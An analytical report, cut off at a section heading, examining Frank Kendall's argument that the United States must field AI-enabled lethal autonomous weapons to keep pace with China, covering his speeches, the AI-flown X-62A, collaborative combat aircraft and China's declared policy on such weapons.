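# Frank Kendall on Military AI as a Race with China

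## Who is Frank Kendall, and why did he keep saying "China, China, China"?

Frank Kendall is an American engineer, lawyer and former defence official. He was Secretary of the Air Force, the civilian head of both the US Air Force and Space Force, from July 2021 to January 2025. During the Obama administration, he ran weapons buying for the whole Pentagon. Since 2010 he has warned that China is building armed forces specifically to beat American ones in the western Pacific. More recently he has argued that the United States must field weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and attack targets on their own. That is the subject of his *Lethal Autonomy*, which Knox Press published in July 2026.

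Kendall now makes his arguments about China and AI together, but for most of his time as secretary, his warnings about China had little to do with AI.

### Engineer, lawyer, weapons buyer

Frank Kendall graduated from the military academy at West Point in 1971, according to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Frank Kendall*. He took a master's degree in aerospace engineering at the California Institute of Technology and spent eleven years on active duty in the Army, some of them in Germany. He then worked in missile defence and weapons research, spent two years as vice president for engineering at Raytheon, the missile maker, and was a consultant for many years. He earned a law degree in 2004, practised human rights law, mostly without pay, and sat on the boards of Amnesty International USA and the Center for Victims of Torture. He went back to the Pentagon in March 2010 and was its chief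 weapons buyer until January 2017.

Critics focus most on his later ties to defence contractors. Responsible Statecraft's *Frank Kendall flies out of revolving door and into Air Force confirmation* (2021) found in his financial disclosures $702,319 in consulting fees from Northrop Grumman and between $500,000 and $1 million in stock in Leidos, where he sat on the board. The article also credits him with an independent streak, because he called the F-35 programme "acquisition malpractice" on television while he was still in charge of buying the fighter. DeCamp, in *Air Force Secretary Says His Priorities are ‘China, China, and China’*, points to his earlier connection to Raytheon and accuses that company of a keen interest in exaggerating the Chinese threat.

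Kendall's link to Raytheon is weak, since he left in 1996. The money from Northrop and Leidos is recent, and Senator Elizabeth Warren held up his nomination over it. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that she relented after he agreed to stay out of matters involving his former clients for four years instead of two and not to seek a waiver. His industry ties don't settle whether he is right, but they are a reason to check his claims against other evidence.

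### What he saw in 2010

Kendall dates his alarm about China to 2010, when he returned to government after fifteen years in industry. He told the Air Force Association, an advocacy group for the service, in September 2021 that he had read the intelligence on China's military modernisation and found it "eminently clear" that China was acquiring specific capabilities to defeat American power projection, the ability to move forces far from home and fight there. In the western Pacific, the United States relies on a small number of aircraft carriers, air bases, satellites and supply hubs to do this. An opponent who can hit those few targets does not have to match the American military plane for plane.

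In a longer version of the story, Kendall says China watched the United States crush Iraq in 1991 and spent the next thirty years building the means to stop the same thing from happening to it. When Susan Rice was President Obama's national security adviser, he told her in a one-line summary that America was the dominant military power on the planet, but that this started to change close to China's shores. He also presented a classified version of the briefing in Congress. After four years outside government, he read the intelligence again in 2021 and concluded that China had sped up.

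### The slogan and the four September speeches

The slogan began as a quip at a breakfast shortly after Kendall took office. Senator Jon Tester asked him what his priorities were, and Kendall said he had three, "China, China, and China." Tester gave him a fist bump. Kendall told the story in his first keynote at the association's annual conference, on 20 September 2021, and admitted the answer was "a little bit glib". Pope of the Air Force's press office counted 27 mentions of China in the speech, three of Afghanistan and one of Russia in *Kendall presents unsparing blueprint for confronting China, other threats*.

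In that speech Kendall put precision missiles at the top of his list of Chinese weapons. He said their range had grown over about twenty years from a few hundred miles to thousands and then to the whole globe, and their targets now included American assets anywhere on Earth or in space. He also listed hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite systems, electronic warfare and long-range air-to-air missiles. His most contestable claim was that China was acquiring a nuclear first-strike capability "whether intended or not". He gave no odds of war, but he was convinced that China did not plan a nuclear one and worried instead about a catastrophic mistake.

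Kendall spent much of the speech complaining about old aeroplanes. He said senators would agree with him about China while forbidding him to retire the C-130s or A-10s based in their states. He was still making the argument that winter, when Informa Markets (2021) reported his remarks about aircraft that had proved useful mainly against insurgents. "If it doesn't threaten China, why are we doing it?" he asked. The slogan was a budget argument as well as a warning, and Congress was a large part of its audience.

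Others at the 2021 conference went further than Kendall. According to *USAF's Three Priorities* (Tirpak, 2021), Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, who ran Air Force strategy, told reporters that China's air force had reached parity in key areas and was ahead in a few, but he did not name the areas.

In his September 2022 keynote, *Secretary Frank Kendall on One Team, One Fight, One Year Later*, Kendall repeated the slogan but said little new about Chinese forces. Most of the speech was about pay, housing, childcare and sexual assault. He was guardedly optimistic about deterring any conflict between major powers, but saw a clear potential for aggression from both China and Russia.

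A year later, Kendall struck a darker tone, telling the 2023 conference that China was preparing for a war, "and specifically for a war with the United States". He pointed to two new branches of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He said the Rocket Force was meant to hit carriers, airfields and command posts, and the Strategic Support Force to win control of space and cyberspace. He also said that war was still "not inevitable" and that he could not speak to China's actual intentions.

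To convey the risk, Kendall asked his listeners to imagine themselves in 1940, judging the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, and in January 2021, judging the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and to compare those with the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The comparison is effective, but both of his examples are wars that happened. An equally fair third example would have been the Soviet attack on West Germany, which he had once served in uniform to deter and which never came. Preparation for war is also weaker evidence of intent than it sounds, as Kendall partly conceded. In the same speech, he told his own forces that they "must be ready for war", which he meant as a way to prevent one.

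In *Implementing Change to Prevail in Great Power Competition*, his last September keynote, Kendall (2024) said he had ordered his intelligence briefers to stop calling China a future or potential threat, because it was "a threat today". He cited its weapons in space, its massive stock of missiles for use against bases and ships, larger exercises that rehearsed an invasion or blockade of Taiwan, and practice at mobilising the whole country. He said war was neither imminent nor inevitable, but was becoming more likely. He also said President Xi Jinping had told the PLA to be ready by 2027, but acknowledged that nobody knew Xi's intent. Listeners often confuse this readiness deadline with a planned attack date.

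Over four years, Kendall moved from giving no estimate of the risk to describing it as rising, though he never put a number on it. The closest he came to measuring it was a remark, which the Hoover Institution recorded in May 2024, that he was more worried than he had been about the Soviets during the Cold War.

### A pacing challenge or a race?

Kendall more formally called China the "pacing challenge", the Pentagon's term for the rival whose progress sets the standard that US forces must match. If a planned aircraft could survive against China's missiles, it should be good enough against anyone else's.

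Washington was calling China a "pacing threat" before Kendall took office. Latham (2025), in *US leaders view China as a 'pacing threat'*, traces the phrase to at least 2020, when defence secretary Mark Esper used it in a speech in Honolulu. Esper's successor, Lloyd Austin, kept the term, and in 2021 he ordered the department to focus on China as its "number one pacing challenge", as Lendon and Kaufman reported in *US military gets 'laser focused' on keeping up with China*. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, explained that Austin meant China was the only country able to challenge the United States economically, technologically, politically and militarily all at once. Kahl added, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Official Talks DOD Policy Role in Chinese Pacing Threat, Integrated Deterrence* (2021), that this did not make conflict inevitable.

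Officials used "pacing challenge" and "pacing threat" inconsistently. The Pentagon's spokesman insisted in the Defense Department's *China Remains 'Pacing Challenge' for U.S., Pentagon Press Secretary Says* that China was a pacing challenge, not a pacing threat, yet Kendall had said "pacing threat" only weeks before. Carlson, Bouffard and Burke (2024) found that people used the two terms interchangeably and that neither had an official definition. The wording has also lost some of its weight since Kendall left. The 2022 National Defense Strategy made China the department's pacing challenge, whereas the January 2026 version lists deterring China as its second priority, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

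A pacing challenge, unlike a race, sets a standard that a military can meet in its own way. If China builds a thousand missiles that can reach an airfield, the United States might respond with concrete shelters and spare runways rather than more missiles. In a race, both sides pursue the same goal and try to reach it first, so every step the rival takes is a reason to go faster.

Kendall spoke of both a race and superiority, and his uses of the two terms largely overlap. In 2023 he said that the United States was in "a race for military technological superiority", which he expected to last for several decades. A race that long has no obvious finishing line, so it is hard to say what winning would look like. Superiority had been a goal from the start. In 2021 he wanted American forces to be stronger than their pacing threats when he left office and to remain so. The race he described in 2023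 was about military technology in general, and he did not speak of a race over autonomy in particular until 2026.

### Seven imperatives, and where autonomy came in

Members of Congress who attended the classified briefing tended to ask what he was doing about it. He answered with seven "operational imperatives", problems the Air Force and Space Force had to solve or else accept too much risk in a war. Kendall set them out in a March 2022 speech, *In Keynote, Kendall Warns ‘Putin Made a Very Serious Miscalculation’*, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine. He tested them against two cases, an invasion of Taiwan and a land attack on a NATO member.

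| Imperative | What it called for | Autonomy or AI in the 2022 speech |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Satellites that keep working under attack, and ways to counter the enemy's | None |
| Battle management | Networks that gather and share information so that commanders decide faster | AI to help process the information |
| Moving targets | Sensors that track many ships, aircraft and missile launchers at once | None |
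| Air dominance | A new fighter and the aircraft that fly with it | One to five autonomous uncrewed aircraft for each crewed one |
| Bases | Dispersal, hardening, deception and air defence for forward airfields | None |
| Long-range strike | The B-21 bomber and supporting systems | Possibly autonomous uncrewed aircraft |
| Readiness for war | Supply, transport and computer systems that survive attack | None |

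Autonomous aircraft were part of two of the seven, though only tentatively in one, and AI served as a decision aid in another. By 2024 Kendall estimated the full cost at roughly $100 billion over five years, about $40 billion of which he considered essential.

The uncrewed aircraft later became known as collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs. These jets fly alongside crewed fighters, which direct them. Kendall compared the fighter pilot to someone "calling plays" for wingmen. His first argument for CCAs was cost. The Air Force could not afford enough crewed fighters to replace those it was retiring, and he wanted uncrewed ones at about half the price or less. They would also be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. A commander could sacrifice one for a major advantage, which Kendall said the Air Force would never do with a crewed aircraft.

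Lethal autonomy is the ability of a weapon to select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. An aircraft that flies itself doesn't have it if a person still makes every decision to shoot. With a human "in the loop", a drone above a column of tanks finds a tank and waits for someone to approve the strike. Under human supervision, or with a human "on the loop", it attacks one tank after another while a person watches and can step in. This already counts as lethal autonomy, because nobody decides on each attack. If there is no supervisor, or the radio link is jammed, the drone fights with no human control beyond its original orders.

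"Calling plays" could mean that a pilot approves each missile launch, or that the pilot orders the wingmen to clear an area of sky and lets their software choose what to shoot. In 2022 Kendall said only that his teams were still working out which plays a pilot could select.

### How much of the message was about AI

Kendall said very little about AI in his early speeches on China. He mentioned it twice in his 2021 keynote, both times referring to American AI. He included it in a list of promising technologies, alongside microelectronics and data analytics, and he reported that the Air Force had for the first time used AI in a live operation to help recognise targets, a job that had taken many people many hours. He did not mention AI in his September keynotes of 2022 and 2023, although in 2022 he listed uncrewed combat aircraft among the imperatives.

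By September 2024, two companies, Anduril and General Atomics, were building the first CCAs, and Kendall had ridden in an F-16 that AI software flew through about a dozen mock engagements. But he still described the Chinese threat in terms of space weapons, missiles, air defences, nuclear forces and cyberspace. In these five speeches, he never described a Chinese AI weapon or claimed that China was ahead in military AI.

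The early record supports a narrower claim than the one Kendall makes today. China's missiles threatened American bases and carriers, crewed aircraft cost too much to buy in the numbers needed, and autonomy was one of several ways to field more aircraft. That reasoning would hold even if the PLA had no interest in AI.

Kendall's book *Lethal Autonomy* focuses on weapons that select their own targets. It discusses how to design forces around them for land, sea, undersea, air, space and cyber warfare, and argues against banning them. Kendall talked about the book on *Are Soldiers Obsolete?*, a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The episode was subtitled "How Autonomy Will Define the Coming Conflict with China".

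## Why does he call it a security risk to go without AI-enabled autonomy?

Kendall makes four claims in arguing for weapons that fight on their own: machines decide faster than people, the United States can afford more uncrewed aircraft than crewed ones, China is pursuing the same technology, and whoever adopts it first gains a decisive advantage. He usually makes these claims together, but they require different evidence and don't all support the same conclusion. The claim about numbers would justify buying many cheap uncrewed jets even if a person approved every shot.

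Kendall stated this conclusion most bluntly on 2 May 2024, after flying in a software-controlled fighter jet. "It's a security risk not to have it," he told the Associated Press, whose report VOA published as *US Air Force leader takes AI-controlled fighter jet ride* (2024).

### An hour in the X-62A

The jet was the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force uses to test AI software at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It imitated the handling of other aircraft until a 2022 upgrade gave it enough computing power for AI programs to fly it. The programs learn in a simulator and then fly the real jet, and the flight data goes back into the simulator for more training. The X-62A flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023 and had made only about two dozen similar flights by the time Kendall flew in it.

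Kendall sat in front, with a safety pilot behind him who could take over. According to the Air Force's own account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* by Hatch and Kozaitis, neither of them touched the controls during several runs against another aircraft. The jet flew at more than 800 km/h, put him under five times the force of gravity and came within about 305 metres of a second F-16 flown by a human.

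At one point the two jets chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to fire a missile. According to Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*, Kendall said soon afterwards that the contest was roughly even and that the opponent was a "very good" pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours. He added that a less experienced pilot would have lost, which is plausible, but the AI did not fly against one that day.

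By July 2026 Kendall was making a slightly stronger claim. He told a roundtable at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, that the AI was "already as good as our best pilots at this at least", Military Times reported. In 2024 he had described a rough draw with one very good pilot. The qualification "at this at least" is important because it limits the claim to this kind of fight. He also recalled that the exercise had a floor of 10,000 feet, and that each time the turning jets sank to it, the AI climbed back up and rejoined the fight. Its obeying a safety limit in the middle of a hard turn is arguably a better reason to trust the software than the result against a human pilot.

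Outsiders can't easily check how typical his flight was. The Associated Press reported that some versions of the software were beating human pilots, but it gave no tally. Air Force officials would not tell Defense One who had won the first dogfight in September 2023.

### What a dogfight leaves out

The X-62A flights show that software trained largely in simulation can fly a real fighter aggressively, close to another aircraft, without hitting it. This is difficult to do, and sceptics of autonomous flight should take it seriously. Kendall went further after his hour in the air. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war.

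Turning well is a small part of that decision. In long-range combat, pilots may never see each other, and the outcome depends on who detects the other first, whose missile reaches further and whose radar and radio still work under jamming. A circling fight at a few hundred metres tests very little of this. Kendall thinks China is investing in long-range combat. He said in December 2026 that it was building air-to-air missiles of longer and longer range, which could threaten the tanker aircraft that American fighters need for fuel.

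The software also didn't have to identify its enemy, because there was only one opponent and everyone involved knew which aircraft it was. In July 2026, Kendall argued that commanders should "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill (Stassis, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026). His example was an Army rifle range, where a soldier decides whether to shoot at targets as they pop up. He could easily imagine AI being perfect at that, but whoever builds a rifle range decides in advance which targets are hostile.

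*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a case from the same month in which nobody had done that sorting. On 6 July, Russian drones flying beyond their operators' control attacked Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, using software trained to find fuel canisters. One miscalculated its path and exploded near three civilians running for shelter, killing them all. The immediate fault was in navigation rather than recognition. Still, training a drone to recognise canisters does not teach it to hold off when people are nearby, and neither would training it to dogfight.

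Kendall's standard is fair because he compares the machine with the person who would otherwise shoot, and people make terrible mistakes. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, though he acknowledges such mistakes in the title. He opens with his Ranger platoon's long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Showing that a machine meets Kendall's standard would require error rates for people and machines in the same confusing situations, with civilians present, because an even score against a good fighter pilot is evidence about a different skill.

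### The cost of one second

Kendall made his strongest claim about speed at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual gathering of defence officials and executives in California, on 2 December 2023. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," he said, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He said people could supervise the AI, but a side that tried to intervene would also lose. He reasoned that time is the critical factor on a battlefield and that AI needs far less of it than a person does.

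An illustration, not drawn from any test, shows how a delay can matter. Two jets fly straight at each other at 550 mph, or about 246 metres per second each, so the gap between them shrinks by about 490 metres every second. If they start 300 metres apart, they pass each other in about 0.6 seconds, before a person who needs one second can approve a shot. If they start 50 kilometres apart, they have about 100 seconds, and the same approval takes about one per cent of that time.

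At long range, then, a single human decision takes little of the available time, but many decisions add up. If the pilot has to judge ten targets at five seconds each, that uses half of the 100 seconds, and incoming missiles would leave even less time. Kendall made a similar point in CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), saying that when too much is happening at once, even the best pilots simplify a fight and fall back on a few basic things they know they must do. He thought machines did not have this limit.

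Kendall's speed argument is strong for close combat, missile defence and fights with many targets at once. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building or a parked launcher, where taking a minute to think may make no difference. In saying "you will lose", Kendall also assumes that the enemy has already taken people out of the decision. If both sides wait for human approval, neither falls behind, so his speed argument depends on his argument about China.

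Kendall's argument also leaves the role of human supervisors unclear. He told the Associated Press in 2024 that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used. But if a supervisor would lose the fight by stepping in, oversight during the fastest engagements amounts to watching. People would still have control beforehand, when they test the system, choose where to send it and tell it what it may attack.

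Kendall faced this choice himself in 1975, when he worked in the command centre of a Hawk air defence battery in Europe. His console had a switch marked "automatic" that would have let the radars and missiles shoot down aircraft on their own. "We never, ever put that switch on automatic," he recalled. He told the story to show that lethal autonomy is old. It also shows that soldiers facing the Soviet air force had the faster option and left it off, though war never tested that decision. An army can have an autonomous mode and save it for an emergency, which is a more modest policy than routinely taking people out of the loop.

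### Three drones for the price of one fighter

Kendall's interest in cheap autonomous weapons goes back to the third offset strategy, the Pentagon's effort from about 2014 to 2016 to regain a technological lead. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, championed the strategy and held that people teamed with machines would beat machines alone. In ChinaTalk's March 2026 interview, *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, Kendall recalled Work announcing that the answer was robotics. Kendall replied that this was fine, "but that doesn't tell you what to build". He and a small team came up with a formula of range, affordable quantity and autonomy, meaning that American forces should fight from further away, with weapons cheap enough to buy in bulk, and automate more of the work. He says they never finished the job and that his book is an attempt to do so.

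The Air Force's version of the formula was the collaborative combat aircraft, or CCA. An F-35A cost $80 million to $100 million in early 2024, and the service wanted CCAs for roughly $30 million each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous, Armed and Dangerous* (2024). At those prices, $15 billion buys 500 CCAs or between 150 and 190 F-35As. This comparison leaves out fuel, maintenance and the crewed fighters that direct the CCAs, but including them would have to change the figures a great deal to close the gap.

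In June 2026 the programme's head, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, said that the exact cost was classified but that the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal of a third of an F-35's price, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

Commanders may not treat the jets as cheap enough to lose. By 2024, planners expected CCAs to need regular maintenance and did not intend to send them routinely on one-way missions. The number the Air Force needs is also uncertain. Kendall called the early planning figure of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrary" in Janes' *Aiming high*. Wargames at the Mitchell Institute found that large numbers of simple CCAs would do more against China than a few sophisticated ones. But the glowing description of their effect came from an executive at Kratos, which hoped to sell such aircraft to the Air Force.

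The programme is now moving into production:

- In April 2026 one of General Atomics' prototypes crashed shortly after take-off. Test flights of that model stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix.
- In June the Air Force ordered production from both General Atomics and Anduril. It plans to buy more than 150 jets by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.
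- In late July Anduril's Ohio factory finished its first aircraft, which Stassis (2026), in *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, calls semi-autonomous.
- In September Kendall's successor, Troy Meink, set a goal of 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, notes that this was more than the service had recently planned.
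- In early December a General Atomics jet launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay in an Air Force test, as Singsit reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026).

The software that will fly these jets on missions is less settled than the airframes. Three companies are competing to supply it, and the Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. Launching a missile shows that the aircraft can carry and release a weapon, but it gives little evidence of how much of the decision to shoot the software could handle.

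The number of aircraft affects the need for autonomy because each one adds to the pilot's workload. A general told the magazine in 2024 that F-22 pilots in experiments comfortably managed up to six CCAs alongside their other tasks. If each of the six needs separate permission for every shot, the pilot becomes the bottleneck, as in the ten-target example. That is a good reason to delegate some decisions, but it does not establish which ones.

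### Who is ahead?

Kendall's public view of the competition has varied. At the Reagan Forum in 2023, he said the United States still had an edge in AI but that it was shrinking. The following May, the Associated Press reported no indication that China had tested AI-flown jets outside a simulator. That was some evidence of an American lead, but it is now two and a half years old.

In March 2026 Kendall told ChinaTalk that automated weapons were going to be the norm and that the United States had to "win a race with China" to make the change. "I couldn't say we were winning right now," he said. He thought the two countries were close, but feared that China would be more open-minded and "steal a march on us". He gave no example of Chinese open-mindedness, and an outsider would find the claim hard to judge.

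He sounded more confident that December in an interview with Altman (2026), in *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up*. He said American aircraft were "probably ahead" in surviving attack, in sensing and in tying systems together, though China might build more of its new fighters. The two statements are compatible, because in March he was talking about who would switch to automated forces first, and in December mostly about stealth and crewed fighters. He also told Altman that he had been away for a couple of years, had seen no intelligence in that time and was reading the same public documents as everyone else. He had already been out of office for more than a year by the March interview, so neither statement has the authority of his earlier briefings.

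China is building uncrewed combat aircraft. Altman's article describes the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, as one of many such types now flying. China is also flight-testing two very large stealthy flying wings, one as big as the American B-2 bomber. Kendall said China was pursuing its own versions of CCAs. The flying wings, however, left him "a little mystified", and he guessed they might be for surveillance or perhaps some specialised strikes.

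Satellite photographs can show that these aircraft exist and roughly how big they are, but not whether software or a distant operator is flying them, or whether the software could pick a target. A stealthy drone under remote control would be a serious threat, but it wouldn't be an example of lethal autonomy. The public evidence supports the claim that China is pursuing uncrewed combat aircraft on a large scale. It is too thin to establish who is ahead on autonomy, so Kendall's "close" is an informed guess.

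### Does the first to change over win?

After his flight in 2024, Kendall predicted that there would soon be two types of air force, those that put this technology in their aircraft and those that "fall victim to those who do". He also spoke of a race that day but did not name China. The publisher goes further in its promotional description of Kendall's book, saying that AI and autonomous weapons will make current militaries "almost entirely obsolete". The Washington Examiner's *Unmanned tanks, planes, battleships, and more* gives a milder summary of his warning, that the United States could be left behind if it does not transform its forces.

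Falling far behind a rival is a different danger from failing to come first. A military that still waited for human approval in every close fight, years after its rival had stopped, might well lose badly. If it made the change a year after its rival, it would be worse off mainly if a war broke out during that year. Kendall's claim of a "security risk" depends only on the first danger being real. His claim that there is a race with China depends on something closer to the second, and he has offered much less support for it.

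Kendall's favourite precedent, the 1991 Gulf War, gives his argument mixed support. He told CSIS that American planners expected 10,000 or 20,000 casualties, but American forces suffered a couple of hundred, thanks to systems he had worked on earlier in his career. That technological advantage was decisive, but it came against Iraq rather than an equal. Kendall told ChinaTalk that he later watched American dominance slip away as China modernised.

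The pace of the American programme also makes a sudden, decisive changeover look unlikely. Even if everything goes to plan, the Air Force will have about 500 CCAs in 2032, about eleven years after Kendall ordered them fielded in large numbers, and crewed fighters will still direct them. China may move faster, but it too would have to build the aircraft, train people to use them and find out what goes wrong, and a rival would probably see some of this.

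A review of Kendall's book, *Lethal Autonomy: Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, calls him uniquely qualified to write on the subject but notes that some technologies turn out to be less revolutionary than their advocates predict. The reviewer thinks it matters less whether a technology works than whether leaders have asked the right strategic questions before they reorganise their forces around it.

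### Kendall's own cautions

Kendall would probably accept much of that. He told ChinaTalk that going fast in the wrong direction wastes time and money, and that the Pentagon should think carefully about what to buy before rushing to buy it. He also said he was sure that a lot of things in his book were wrong. One of the hosts objected that long analysis makes little sense when the technology changes so quickly. Kendall replied that technology tends to come in waves, in which a breakthrough comes first and people then work out how to use it, and that the services need standing teams who can do that work quickly.

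He also wants AI to be tested before it is trusted. Right after saying "let the AI do it", he added, "But you got to be confident of that." In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), he said operators need to build up a basis for trusting CCAs over time, through simulations and exercises. He suggested using simulation to check whether operators' interventions were necessary, too. This is one of his more useful ideas, because it would test his claim from the Reagan Forum. He would have evidence for keeping people out of the loop if overriding the AI nearly always made things worse, but would have to give up some speed if it often prevented a mistake.

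The obstacle Kendall worries about most is cultural. In March 2026 he complained that the services were just adding uncrewed systems to their existing forces. He admitted that he had done something similar with CCAs, although he wanted several for each fighter rather than one. He pointed out that Ukraine has whole brigades built around drones, while the US Army was not even talking about creating one. If he is right, a faster AI programme would not be enough to win the race with China, because the delay comes from officers' reluctance to give up what they already have.

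Kendall himself has had to adjust to the idea of replacing crewed fighters. In January 2025, a week before he left office, he said the Air Force would find it incredibly difficult to let go of the pilot's central role, and that he was "not quite ready" to stop developing crewed fighters. By December 2026, according to Altman, he wanted drones to replace crewed fighters like the F-16.

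## Would China ignore the ethical limits that the United States accepts?

Kendall's argument about speed depends on an enemy who no longer waits for human approval. He has warned of such an enemy for ten years, usually in moral terms, saying that Americans take care not to kill civilians and others won't. This confuses two limits. The law of armed conflict, the international rules on the use of force in war, requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm to civilians, while a human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to approve each attack. A military could give up human approval and still obey the law, provided its machines were accurate enough.

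Kendall (2026), in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons*, an excerpt from his book, suggests that the United States apply a stricter standard for civilian harm when machines make the decision, and he sees "no reason to relax" the present one.

Kendall's warning about adversaries combines four claims: China's declared policy is looser than America's, its conduct in war would also be looser, looser rules help win battles, and American rules constrain American forces. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

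### From "others" to China

In August 2016 Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told an Army conference in Virginia about an Israeli experiment. A tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed its gun at the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. According to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?*, he said it "would take nothing" to automate firing back, and that others would do it. "They are not going to be as constrained as we are," he said, without saying who "they" were.

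Kendall was partly arguing with his boss, Robert Work, who expected people working with machines to outperform machines alone, at least in the near future. Kendall thought Work might be right in some cases but doubted the advantage would last. He also knew the software could fail badly, and cited an image-recognition program that had described a baby holding a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat.

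Three Army leaders objected after the speech. Patrick Murphy, the Army's second-ranking civilian, agreed that competitors and terrorists had different values but said the Army would not compromise its own. General David Perkins said that nobody can recall an artillery shell if a school bus drives into its path, so commanders do their checking before they fire. He would put weapons with far more autonomy through the same process. Kendall now proposes something similar, with human judgement coming before the weapon's release.

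A Pentagon spokesman then clarified that Kendall had never suggested changing American policies or values. Kendall had warned that the United States would be at "a fundamental disadvantage" if it didn't automate, yet his department was now saying that he had not proposed to do anything about it.

Kendall was more tentative in another speech from his years as weapons buyer. He said the United States would go on protecting innocent people, but "I'm not sure that others will," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Battlefield Transformations*.

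By July 2024 Kendall no longer had doubts. He said in Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) that America's adversaries "won't be bothered by this at all." He predicted that they would field weapons "without regard to collateral damage" and would relax their limits further as the fighting got harder. American commanders would face the same pressure, though he did not say so.

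China appears mainly in other people's descriptions of Kendall's argument. When he spoke about AI at the Reagan Forum in December 2023, the U.S. Air Force introduced his remarks as a response to "China and other adversaries". The reporters who interviewed him in July 2024 wrote that he was worried about adversaries, "namely China", but the quotation they printed doesn't mention any country. Kendall himself named China in March 2026, when he told ChinaTalk that the country might be "more open-minded" than the United States about reorganising its armed forces, which has little to do with ethics. In the excerpt from his book, he returns to the less specific "some nation-states and groups".

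Kendall himself never accuses China in these statements of planning to ignore ethical limits. His listeners could reasonably have inferred it, though, because he had spent his years as secretary telling them that China was the adversary that mattered.

Other officials have been less careful. The Decoder reported that Lieutenant General Richard Moore, who ran Air Force plans, contrasted America's "Judeo-Christian society" and its moral compass with potential adversaries he did not name. President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), asserting without an example that competitors already use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

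### What China has declared

China's stated position on fully autonomous lethal weapons is closer to a ban than that of the United States. In April 2018 China's delegation to the United Nations talks on conventional weapons backed a ban on using these weapons, though not on developing them. The US government does not support a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

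The catch is in China's definition. In a working paper for the same talks, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop them once they start.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn on their own and can outgrow what people expect of them.

This definition does not cover a drone with an off switch or one that picks its own targets accurately. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop. China could therefore honour such a ban and still build nearly everything Kendall describes. In a 2022 paper, China defined unacceptable weapons by much the same features and treated autonomous weapons that stay under human control as acceptable. It did not explain in any detail what a person would have to do to be in control.

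The United States issued a political declaration on military AI in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. China was not among them. Neither was India, according to Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*. India's absence suggests that a government can stay out for reasons other than a plan to fight without rules.

The first claim is fairest as a claim about openness. The Pentagon has published its procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and China has no known public equivalent. This makes Chinese policy harder to check, but it doesn't show that the policy is looser.

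### How China might behave

Declared policy is a poor guide to conduct, and there is little conduct to examine because China has not fought a major war since 1979. Analysts have to infer how it would act in a war from its weapons programmes, military writing and political system.

Some of the inference rests on very little evidence. *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) reports that retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman said China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were all aiming to replace human decision-makers. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically, but he offered no evidence that China was building one. Another retired American officer in the same article pointed out that a land mine, long part of the US arsenal, can't tell friend from foe either.

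The evidence that a rival accepts fewer ethical limits is stronger for Russia than for China. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies Russia as the country closest to a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and describes Russia's V2U drone as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that the West accepts. The paper is inconsistent about how far Russia has got, stating early on that nobody has fielded full autonomy and near the end that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Either way, Russian behaviour in Ukraine shows that Kendall's unnamed "others" exist. It shows much less about China, which has a different army and is not at war.

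The Chinese Communist Party also has its own reasons to keep people in charge. The PLA answers to the Party, and Party leaders have always worried about losing their hold on it. According to The Decoder, Mark Metcalf, a retired US naval officer who lectures at the University of Virginia, argued that if an algorithm controls a weapon, in the worst case "the party loses control". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defence experts also worry about unreliable technology and the strategic risks of deploying some AI weapons. These experts don't set policy, but their worries sound a lot like those of American officers.

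Metcalf's argument could also support the opposite conclusion, because leaders who distrust their officers might prefer a machine that carries out orders exactly and never defects. The Party's wish for control gives some reason to doubt that China would rush to take people out of the loop. But it gives almost no indication of how much civilian harm China would accept, since a Party that tightly controls its weapons could still use them to attack a city.

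### Do looser rules win battles?

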